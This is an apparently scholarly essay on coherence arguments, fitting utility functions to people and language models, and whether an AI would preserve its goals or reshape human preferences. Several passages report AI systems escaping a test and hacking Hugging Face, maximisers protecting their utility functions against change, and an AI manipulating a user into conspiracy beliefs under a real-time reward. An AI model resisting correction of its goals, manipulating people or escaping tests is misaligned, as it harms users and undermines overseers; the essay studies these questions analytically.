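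John Broome gives a harder case. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. He explains that staying at home would look cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering. So we split staying at home into two options, $H_R$ when the alternative is Rome and $H_M$ when it is mountaineering. If $R$ is Rome and $M$ is mountaineering, his preferences become

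$$H_R \succ R \succ M \succ H_M,$$

which is a perfectly good ranking. The trouble is that we could do the same for anyone. Broome calls this the *emptiness problem*. If any difference at all can split an option in two, then transitivity doesn't forbid any pattern of choices.

He suggests two remedies. We could count two options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we could let any difference distinguish two options, but require people to be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference. Both remedies require someone to judge which differences justify a preference.

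Followers of David Hume find this hard to accept. Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009), also by Broome, describes a moderate Humean as someone who holds that no single preference is irrational but some combinations are. Broome argues that this position is untenable, because no pattern of real choices is irrational without a rule about which differences matter, and such a rule makes some single preferences irrational.

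Dreier defends the moderate position by suggesting that we ask Maurice whether he cares how the option he takes is related to the one he turns down. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences form a circle, or had noticed and didn't care, they are irrational after all. Specifically, we ask him to compare mountaineering with staying at home after turning down Rome. He can never face that choice in practice, but if he would rather stay at home, he does distinguish this from staying at home after turning down mountaineering.

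Mamou objects that the test can miss people who have good reasons for their choices. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice. She loves skiing, so she prefers mountaineering to staying at home, and she likes Rome even more than skiing. But she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home, so she chooses home over Rome. We should split the Rome option, but asking her about two ways of staying at home wouldn't reveal this. Dreier could ask about every possible split, but then Mauricette would have to make many imaginary comparisons before anyone could call her rational.

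Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes a description of the options already includes everything relevant to the agent, so the theory can't show whether the description is right. This seems correct, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to fit a utility function to a person's choices. They must first decide when two situations are the same from that person's point of view, and the choices don't settle this. Dreier's question would often help, despite Mauricette, because people can usually say something about why they chose as they did.

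### Functions over states

The claim has some content if the function is restricted to *states*, which are snapshots of the world at one moment. The alignment researcher Richard Ngo considers a traveller who pays \$50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. If only the traveller's location and remaining money matter at any moment, and more money is better, then no utility function fits the trip.

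However, the restriction also excludes some ordinary goals. Ngo's example is an author who hopes that at least one person will read her book every year for a thousand years. In the final year there may be no record of earlier readers, so no snapshot would show whether she succeeded. Shah suggested a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end. Playing only the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest wouldn't achieve this. Many moral commitments also seem to depend on past events, as keeping a promise depends on having made one.

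Defining utility over states also restricts behaviour less than it appears to. Travellers who return to San Francisco are older and remember the journey, so a defender of the claim can always count their return as a new state. And a function that gives every state the same score fits any behaviour, because an agent that is indifferent to everything may do anything. To refute the claim that an agent has a utility function over states, we have to ignore most details of the states and assume that the agent isn't indifferent too often.

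A commenter on Ngo's essay proposed a way to choose the details. Two histories belong in the same group if no training process, or anything else that selects between agents, is likely to distinguish between them, and only groups are given utilities. The exact pattern a twitching robot follows is unlikely to matter to any such selection, so that pattern would share a group with many others, and no utility function could rank it above them. This rule still allows the example of the author's thousand years of readers but excludes Shah's construction. It also turns a mathematical claim into a prediction about what shapes agents in our world.

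### Goods and prices

Economists have a stricter test for utility functions over goods, and it needs only a list of purchases. Suppose a shopper visits a fruit stall twice. Basket A holds one apple and two oranges, and basket B holds two apples and one orange.

| Day | Prices | Cost of A | Cost of B | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | apple \$1, orange \$2 | \$5 | \$4 | A |
| Tuesday | apple \$2, orange \$1 | \$4 | \$5 | B |

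On Monday she could have had everything in B and a third apple for her \$5. If she always likes more fruit, that is better than B, yet she took A. On Tuesday she could have had everything in A and a third orange, yet she took B. Writing $u(3,1)$ for the utility of three apples and one orange, a function that fits both days would need

$$u(A) \ge u(3,1) > u(B) \quad\text{and}\quad u(B) \ge u(1,3) > u(A),$$

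which is impossible.

These purchases violate the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*. Let $p^t$ be the prices on occasion $t$ and $x^t$ the basket she buys, so that $p^t \cdot x^t$ is what she spends. Her purchase directly reveals a preference for $x^t$ over $x^s$ if she could have afforded $x^s$ at the time, which means that $p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot x^s$. Several purchases can also link two baskets in a chain. The axiom is that

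$$\text{if } x^t \text{ is revealed preferred to } x^s, \text{ directly or by a chain, then } p^s \cdot x^s \le p^s \cdot x^t.$$

In other words, on the day she buys $x^s$, the basket $x^t$ must not be cheaper.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that this condition is exactly enough. For any finite list of purchases at positive prices, the axiom holds if and only if some utility function that rises with every good fits them all. His proof also shows how to build the function. Suppose the shopper had bought B on Monday and A on Tuesday, spending \$4 each time. The other basket would have cost \$5 on both days, so she'd have violated nothing. With $a$ apples and $o$ oranges, one function that fits these purchases is

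$$u(a,o) = \min(a + 2o,\; 2a + o).$$

A basket's score is the lower of its cost at Monday's prices and its cost at Tuesday's. A basket that costs \$4 on either day can score at most 4, and A and B both score exactly 4. Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's function, this one only ranks the baskets, so the sizes of the gaps between its values mean nothing.

So a claim about goods and prices can be false, and real shoppers do sometimes violate the axiom. But the test assumes that an apple on Monday is the same good as an apple on Tuesday, that the shopper always wants more, and that her tastes stay the same. If she went off oranges overnight, a different utility function could fit each day's purchase, and the violation would be evidence of changed tastes rather than confusion. The test also depends on prices changing. If they had been the same on both days and she had only spent more on Tuesday,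 she couldn't have violated the axiom whatever she bought.

### Hypothetical choices and short descriptions

Shah's construction uses only an agent's actions in a world where each action has a known result. In such a world, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require little more than transitivity, which we can satisfy by ranking the history the agent chose above the ones it didn't. The theorem covers far more choices, including those between lotteries that the agent may never face.

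We can therefore learn more by asking what Ada would do in other circumstances. Suppose she can choose between two complete histories. In the first, the trader never comes, and she keeps her apple and her dollar. In the second, she makes three swaps and ends up with an apple and 97 cents. The swap-loving function assigns 0 to the first history and 3 to the second, so if she picks the first, that function is wrong.

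A defender could say that Ada enjoys swaps only if she agrees to them one at a time. Similarly, a function fits the choices of Allais's gamblers if winning nothing after turning down a sure \$2,400 counts as a worse outcome than just winning nothing. Hypothetical choices can refute a utility function only if we settle the list of outcomes beforehand and don't add to it when a prediction fails.

Such additions count against a utility function if we require it to be simple. Fernandez argues in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that we should ask whether it is a good idea to model a system as a utility maximiser, not whether it is possible. It is a good idea for a chess program, because we can predict its next move much more quickly by asking what we would play if we wanted to win than by working through its source code by hand.

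Fernandez makes the comparison more exact with two computer programs that predict the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" again and again. The other models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement that scores highest on a utility function that favours whatever the robot actually does. The second program is longer and predicts no better. So the utility function fits the robot, but we can describe the robot's behaviour more briefly without it. Program length depends on the programming language, but changing the language shifts it by at most a fixed amount, whatever system the program predicts.

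Shah answered that finding it quicker to model a system as pursuing goals isn't by itself a reason to fear the system. Many of his relatives understand their laptops best this way, and they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. This is a fair reply to the practical version of the test, which depends on what the observer knows, but it is weaker against the version that compares the lengths of programs.

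Physical limits also rule out most policies. If an agent observes one of two things at each step, then after 300 steps there are $2^{300}$ possible sequences of observations, or about $10^{90}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A policy with no pattern would need a separate entry for each sequence, and no machine could store them all. So every real agent has a policy with a shorter description, but a short description needn't mention a goal, as "always twitch" shows.

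### Does training remove the strange cases?

In 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose money pumps Shah had been criticising, replied in a comment under Shah's essay that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. He argued that almost any environment used for reinforcement learning grades an AI on later outcomes, so strategies that go in circles get lower grades. Natural selection does something similar to animals, which is why they mostly behave as though they had ranked their desires. An AI could in theory very strongly prefer histories full of circular trades, but training would remove that preference. As evidence Yudkowsky cited a recent incident in which AI agents broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. He argued that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to do this.

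Another commenter answered that the argument has two parts: that the AI cares about outcomes, and that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave in alarming ways, such as gathering resources and resisting interference. Shah's point was only that the second part doesn't establish the first. An agent might, for instance, want to avoid all planning and act at random, and could do so perfectly without threatening anybody. The commenter agreed that training is a good argument for the first part, especially now that developers train AI systems on tasks whose results a program can check, and strongly expects powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But this is a prediction about what developers will do, and it doesn't follow from any coherence theorem.

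A third participant objected that "coherence arguments" is the best name available for the whole family, including the part about training, and that people keep defining it too narrowly. This is mostly a dispute about a label, but it led to a useful example of a play stock market in a school, where the pupils don't care how much pretend money they end up with and just want the prices to show their favourite numbers. Nobody would take the easy profits available throughout the market. The third participant replied that those pupils would soon run out of money, and that pupils who traded consistently would dominate the market. This is right if some pupils want the money, but if none do, nobody will take advantage of the others' trades.

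Yudkowsky's comment does show that Shah's construction is a poor guide to AI systems that developers train on results. If Ada were a program graded on the value of her fruit and money, each circle would cost her three cents and lower her grade, so training would tend to break the habit. But a preference about histories that doesn't lower the grade, such as a preference for greeting the user before starting work, could survive training. Developers can also deliberately train an AI to care about more than outcomes by grading how it does a task, for example by rewarding it for asking permission before it spends money.

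The other side establishes only that the mathematics alone doesn't predict what an AI will care about. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't contradict this, since he relies on facts about training. Neither argument gives much help to designers who want a utility function for a person. People aren't trained on a known score, and some of what they value, such as keeping a promise or playing a song to the end, depends on how events unfold as well as on the final outcome. Functions over outcomes alone would leave these values out, while functions over whole histories can include them but could fit any other behavior just as well.

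## When a fitted utility function shows what an agent wants

Beth vows at breakfast to give up cake, and at nine that evening she eats a slice. Shah's construction, which rewards an agent for whatever it does, fits her day perfectly. A more useful function would also predict what she does tomorrow, and that prediction could be wrong. But a function could predict what she does every evening of her life and still leave a friend unsure whether she wants another slice or wants the tin hidden.

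Fitting an agent's past choices is easier than predicting new ones, which is easier than identifying what the agent wants. Designers who plan to give an AI a person's utility function need to identify what that person wants. An AI that had only learned to predict Beth's choices might serve her cake every night, even if that isn't what she wants.

### Planners and rewards

The usual way to infer what people want from what they do is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which fits a reward function to their behaviour. Most versions assume that people act optimally apart from random lapses, but if Beth eats cake every evening, her lapses aren't random.

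Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without assuming how rational a person is. They divide the person into a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and weaknesses. Her policy $\pi$ is the result of applying one to the other:

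$$\pi = p(R).$$

An observer sees only the policy, and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. The four pairs below all fit what Beth does at nine in the evening, with the cake in front of her.

| Planner | Reward for eating | Reward for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: takes the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: eats the cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
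| Weak-willed: takes the higher reward by day and the tastiest food at night | −1 | 0 |

If we assume a rational planner, Beth wants the cake and didn't mean her vow. If we assume an anti-rational one, she hates cake and always does what she hates. If we assume an indifferent one, she wants nothing. Most of us would choose the weak-willed planner, under which she wants to abstain but gives in.

Watching Beth for longer doesn't help. Suppose she throws the rest of the cake away the next morning. She could have been weak-willed the night before, or she could be rational and have a reward function that favours eating cake at night and binning it at breakfast. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so there is nothing left to learn from her behaviour. They prove that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some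 planner turns that reward function into $\pi$. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$.

Every pair also has a mirror image. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R),$$

so a person with exactly the opposite wants and the opposite planner behaves in exactly the same way.

The loss from choosing the wrong pair can be about as large as possible. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, and an AI has to bring Beth cake or hide it without knowing which she wants. If its choice is worth −1 to her and the alternative was worth 1, she loses 2, the largest loss possible. By tossing a coin, the AI could reduce her expected loss to 1. A theorem by the AI researcher Tom Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply here, implies that an AI with no information about the reward can't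 guarantee a loss smaller than half the largest possible.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Fernandez's comparison of program lengths relies on the same principle but, surprisingly, doesn't get rid of the sillier accounts of Beth.

Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. Any pair that fits Beth contains enough information to work out her policy, since we only have to apply the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But the indifferent pair is hardly more complex than the policy, because it consists of the policy and a reward of zero for everything. If $p_\pi$ is the indifferent planner, then for every pair $(p, R)$ that fits,

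$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of two short pieces of code. The account on which Beth wants nothing is therefore about as simple as any account can be. The same is true of a rational planner whose reward is 1 for whatever she does, and of its mirror image. Simplicity can't distinguish a sensible pair from its own mirror image either, because reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the program.

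Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is more complex than these, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. This part is a conjecture. If the shortest way to describe Beth's behaviour were to describe her real wants and weaknesses, the sensible pair would be about as simple as the others, though it still wouldn't stand out.

Their evidence is that human irrationality takes a lot of detail to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would need the size of every such effect in every situation. People also disagree about what is irrational. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's gambles in 1974, they disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed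 their minds after hearing an argument. So an account of Beth's mistakes includes information about whoever is judging them, and her policy doesn't contain that information.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the silly pairs, since they can run about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex still allows a mixed pair that treats Beth as indifferent in some situations and perfectly rational in the rest. A programming language could give the sensible pair a one-letter name, but its designer would already have to know which pair was sensible.

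### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

We can't rule out the bad pairs from behaviour alone. We also need what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about what people want or how rational they are that we can't deduce from observation. For Beth, we might assume that a calm decision at breakfast shows what she wants better than a hungry one at night, or that people tend to regret their mistakes. Her regret is more behaviour, consistent with every kind of planner, so it is evidence of a mistake only if we make such an assumption.

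The idea that people are rational apart from random slips is a normative assumption too, and a bad one for Beth. In a common version, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. If she eats cake on 27 evenings out of 30, she eats it nine times as often as she abstains, so the best estimate is that eating is worth $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ more to her than abstaining. The more reliably she breaks her vow, the higher the estimate of how much she wants cake. Owain Evans and colleagues avoid this by modelling a person's particular weaknesses, such as short-sighted planning, and estimating them together with the person's preferences.

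Looking inside an agent can also help show what it wants. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that he is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. The two rewards are exact opposites, but in this hand they lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad. This works only if we know what the variables in the code stand for, and the equivalent is much harder to establish for a human brain.

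People work out what others want all the time and often agree, so it's fair to ask how much the theorem matters in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity. They don't see their result as a reason for despair, and hope that a few modest assumptions plus enough data will suffice.

The mirror images are the smallest practical problem, because designers can rule out a planner that always does the opposite of what a person wants. Choosing between two sensible pairs is harder. Beth may be weak-willed at night, or she may be needlessly strict with herself at breakfast and right to enjoy her cake. Her friends might disagree about which is true, and an AI would have to hide the cake in the first case and serve it in the second.

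The same difficulty arises when somebody influences Beth. Suppose an advertisement gets her to buy a cake she had no interest in. Either the advertisement gave her a new want, or it made her act against the wants she already had. Her behaviour fits both descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann use the second to define manipulation. They say an AI overrides a person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves that function badly. They acknowledge that, on this definition, an AI that merely fails to cure her irrationality also overrides her reward function. Applying the definition also requires first deciding which reward function was hers.

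### Fitting utilities to language models

Language models are easier to study than Beth in one respect, because researchers can ask a model the same question many times without its earlier answers affecting the later ones. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this to fit utility functions to 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

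Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers treated the utility of each outcome $x$ as a random quantity with a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. They assumed that these quantities are independent and follow bell curves. The gap between the utilities of $x$ and $y$ then follows a bell curve too, whose mean $m$ and variance $v$ are

$$m = \mu(x) - \mu(y), \qquad v = \sigma^2(x) + \sigma^2(y).$$

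The model chooses $x$ whenever this gap is positive, which happens with probability $\Phi(m/\sqrt{v})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For example, if a kayak has a mean of 1, ten dollars has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 1/2, the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time.

This fit can fail, which makes it more informative than Shah's construction. The fitted function has to account for the 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes with only a thousand numbers. Mazeika and colleagues tested it on comparisons they hadn't used for fitting, and report that it predicted them more accurately for larger models. Circular preferences also became rarer as models got larger, with a probability below 1% for the largest. For larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. The researchers could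 also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity.

"Utility Engineering" concludes that coherent value systems emerge as language models grow, and some of the values it reports are alarming. The utility function fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

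Fitting these utilities also required a normative assumption. When a comparison was close, GPT-4o often picked "A" whichever outcome that letter stood for, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked "B". Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always picks "A" counts as indifferent. They argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. That may well be right, but it is a claim about the model's planner, and a model that preferred the letter A would give the same answers.

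### Better versions of the same outcome

Someone who would rather have a week's holiday than a new bicycle should also prefer a nicer holiday to the bicycle. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) based a test on this idea in *Incoherent Values?*. They began with the outcomes from the earlier study (510 by their count) and excluded any that they couldn't make steadily better or worse in a single respect. They built a "ladder" of seven versions for each remaining outcome, with the original in the middle. An AI model wrote the versions, and people revised some. A second AI model then checked whether the steps were in a clear order, which left 100 ladders.

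The researchers compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 statements, 20 times each, so each model answered about 420,000 questions. For each ladder and statement, this gives seven win rates, $p_1$ to $p_7$, which record how often the model chose each step over the statement. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often:

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \cdots \le p_7.$$

The table shows the percentage of these seven-point curves that met this condition for six models. With reasoning switched on, a model writes out its thinking before it answers.

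| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning raised the score of every GPT-5.4 model but lowered that of GLM-4.5-Hybrid. Scores didn't rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model without a reasoning mode, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. This is evidence against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale, though Ajayi and colleagues note that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

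The models could generally tell which steps were better. Given two steps of the same ladder, GPT-5.4 without reasoning chose the better one 99% of the time. So most failures arise because the model's comparisons with an outside statement are inconsistent with its comparisons within the ladder, not because it misunderstands the ladder.

A single different answer can lower a win rate from 0.95 to 0.90 and make the whole curve fail the test, even though the model still nearly always prefers the ladder's version. That isn't a circular preference, and a money pump couldn't exploit it. But a model that always chooses the outside statement passes, because it scores zero at every step. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had very flat average curves and the fewest curves with a statistically reliable trend.

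A curve can therefore fail even when the model responds to improvements, because its responses aren't consistent enough for one precise utility function to fit. Across all the models, an average of 59.5% of curves passed, but 77.2% had a reliable trend, and a step's position helped predict new choices for about 95% of ladders.

Preferences about investments look more consistent. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models choices between assets that differed only in expected return and risk, for example a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% or a 12% return with one of 20%. The models' rankings were transitive or very nearly so, and they rejected assets that were worse in both respects. The order of a model's preferences was fairly stable, but how strongly it favoured an option could change when the option was moved to a different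 place in the list or when a third asset was added that was plainly worse than another. This instability matters even when the ranking is right, because expected utility depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities.

### From choosing to doing

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model works harder for an outcome that it prefers. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animal species, countries and public policies. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest accuracy among the 28 combinations of model and topic was 0.889.

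Next, they asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese into English. The prompts described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

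The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the work. Work for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, and it wasn't reliably better in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models did no better work to save 1,000 human lives than they did in a competition with nothing at stake.

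The judges could detect better work. When Zhou and Ackerman urged the models to make an effort, quality rose in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the work won 76.8% of comparisons. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped. Offering to fund something harmful made the work worse, and it won 40.5% of comparisons against work with no stated outcome. The researchers had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. So the consequences of a task can affect how well a model does it, but the fitted utilities don't indicate which consequences will.

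This is good evidence that a ranking fitted to A-or-B questions isn't a general motive, but the ranking may still affect some behaviour. A conscientious translator can work equally hard for clients whose politics she dislikes and still vote according to her own. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when they could answer in their own words, such as when asked which painting they would save from a fire. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

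### Fitted preferences and fixed goals

An agent with a fixed goal would pursue it across different tasks and over time. A model whose goal was to save as many lives as possible should have written a better essay when a thousand lives depended on it, unless it didn't believe the offer or was already doing its best. Zhou and Ackerman argue that the models weren't already doing their best, because simply urging them to try harder improved their work. It is harder to rule out that the models didn't believe the offer. Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of the cost, and they didn't test long projects in which a model chooses its own steps, where a goal would have more opportunities to affect what the model does.

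The tests give only indirect evidence about whether a model's preferences last. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, or placed them after long stretches of computer code. They also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended to assign lower utilities to futures with big reversals. This resembles Omohundro's prediction that an agent will protect its goals, but the researchers point out that it doesn't show any model actively resisting change.

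Retraining a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. Buchanan and Foster retrained a model to have whatever attitude to risk they specified, and it matched their targets closely. In at least these two cases, ordinary training could replace the preferences that the researchers measured.

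## Why a stable utility function might stop an AI from reshaping people

A man who lives in a small inland flat wants a house by the sea. An AI whose job is to satisfy his preferences could find him one. It could also talk him into loving the flat, which would be cheaper. Either way, he would end up with a home he wanted.

Stuart Armstrong argued for a stable utility function because it would give an AI no reason to use the second method. He did so in the same online discussion where he remarked that some utility function fits all of a person's decisions.

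### Armstrong's premises

Armstrong first argues that because the AI has to be something of an agent, its model of human preferences has to resemble an agent too. This doesn't quite follow, since a gardener has goals and can look after roses that have none. But an AI that maximises something does need to rank outcomes, so it has to turn whatever it learns from people about their preferences into a ranking. The rest of the argument requires only this.

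He then says that a utility function is stable in a way that people are not. The man may stop caring about the sea after one wet winter, but a function that assigns 10 to the coast and 4 to the flat will still assign those numbers next year.

Finally, he supposes that some stable function encompasses human preferences. He concludes that an AI given this function won't try to transform people into something else in order to satisfy their "preferences". If the AI talked the man into loving his flat, for example, the flat would still score 4.

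Armstrong doesn't claim to have such a function, but he says it might be something like "this is the range of human preferences". Perhaps it would give low scores to futures in which people's preferences fall outside the range that human beings have. An AI that maximised it would avoid turning us into creatures who want only to count grains of sand. But it would have no reason to avoid causing the man's change of heart, because plenty of people love small inland flats and his new preferences would be well inside the range. To protect him, the function would also have to rank the preferences within the range, and Armstrong's tentative description doesn't include such a ranking.

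### Are an agent's goals permanent?

Another participant questioned Armstrong's use of the word "agent". They said most textbooks describe an agent as something that works towards a goal, and don't require the goal to be permanent. An agent could pursue a house on the coast on Monday and one in the mountains on Tuesday, each as efficiently as possible.

Armstrong answered by narrowing his definition to an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function is clear, distinct and, in practice, separate from the rest of the universe. He called this separation Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are different substances. Events in the world can change what such an agent believes, but not how it scores outcomes.

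That settles the dispute about the word, but it makes stability something designers have to achieve. A real AI stores its goals in hardware, which is part of the universe, and people can retrain it. The online essay *Contra "Strong Coherence"* uses "strong coherence" to mean immutable final goals, or roughly, choosing every action to maximise one fixed utility function over states. It argues that real systems are unlikely to have this property, and notes that we can't predict the behaviour of humans or other animals well by assuming their goals never change. The essay describes its conclusions as low-confidence speculation.

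### Why a maximiser keeps its function

We can write Omohundro's argument that a maximiser protects its utility function as an inequality. Suppose an AI with the function $U$ can decide whether its future self will maximise $U$ or some other function $V$. Let $a_U$ be the best thing its future self could do according to $U$, and $a_V$ the best thing according to $V$. The AI still has $U$ when it decides, so it uses $U$ to compare the two futures. Since nothing scores higher on $U$ than $a_U$,

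$$U(a_U) \ge U(a_V),$$

and keeping $U$ is at least as good as switching. A commenter on a post by Armstrong applied the same reasoning to an agent that has to design a new one.

This reasoning depends on $U$ being a function over outcomes. Suppose $V$ gives a billion points to every possible future. The AI could get an enormous score by switching to $V$, but it is trying to bring about the outcomes that $U$ ranks highly, not to get a high score from whichever function it later has. An agent that cared only about its later score would switch.

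The inequality also assumes that the choice of function affects only what the AI does later. This assumption fails for Omohundro's agent that gives itself a desire for revenge, because its rivals respond to the function itself. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an AI with broad human-level abilities might also alter its function to become better at cooperating, bargaining, making promises or resisting blackmail. For example, it might give itself a strong desire to keep its word so that others would trust it with a valuable deal. This works only if the others can observe at least part of the function.

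An AI that keeps its own goals may still have a reason to change ours, depending on how its utility function treats our preferences. The argument so far has assumed only that the function is stable.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a way to work this out. The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning has a set of states, a set of actions and one reward function. Theirs, a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, adds a *cognitive state* $\theta$, which covers anything about a person that affects how they evaluate events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action $a_t$ can affect both the next state of the world $s_{t+1}$ and the person's next cognitive state, with probability

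$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which can score any step, including those where the person is in a different cognitive state. The model can therefore represent the horror a person feels now at the thought of becoming someone who is perfectly content.

In the main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his original self. The two versions of Bob score the AI's actions as follows.

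| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Influenced Bob | +100 | −100 |

Original Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while influenced Bob always wants to see them, even if he stops believing them. No policy is best according to both, so the designers have to choose a rule that turns their scores into a single score for a whole *trajectory*, the sequence of states, cognitive states and actions.

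One natural rule is to let Bob judge each step as he is at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this the *real-time reward*:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Another is to let Bob as he was at the start judge every step, which they call the *initial reward*:

$$U_{\text{IR}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Suppose there are three steps and Bob starts as his original self. If the AI influences him at every step, original Bob scores the first step at −100. By the second step he has changed, so he scores the second and third at +100 each.

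| Who scores the steps | Influence at every step | Do nothing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | +30 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | +30 |

An AI that maximises the real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever there are at least three steps. Over $H$ steps, influencing him scores $100H - 200$, while doing nothing scores $10H$. Bob's first reaction lowers the score for influencing him, but only once.

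Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and can't go back after changing. If the influenced person can get a higher average reward than the original person could, maximising real-time reward over a long enough period means influencing them, however much they dislike the first step. But if influenced Bob gave conspiracy theories only +5, the AI would get more reward by leaving him alone, at +10 a step.

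The paper argues that recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning come close to maximising real-time reward. The reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, which depend on the user's frame of mind at that moment. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues more broadly that AI systems aligned with human intent will tend to change that intent, and that researchers miss this because they treat people's goals as immune to outside influence. Carroll and colleagues' theorem supports a weaker conclusion, that an AI that maximises real-time reward has a reason to influence people when this makes them easier to satisfy and the AI has enough time to benefit.

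### What has to stay fixed

If original Bob is the judge throughout, the AI leaves him alone, because doing so scores +30 and changing him scores −300. Armstrong's argument is strongest in this case. The AI can't improve its score by changing Bob's mind about conspiracy theories, because the scores don't depend on what he later comes to think.

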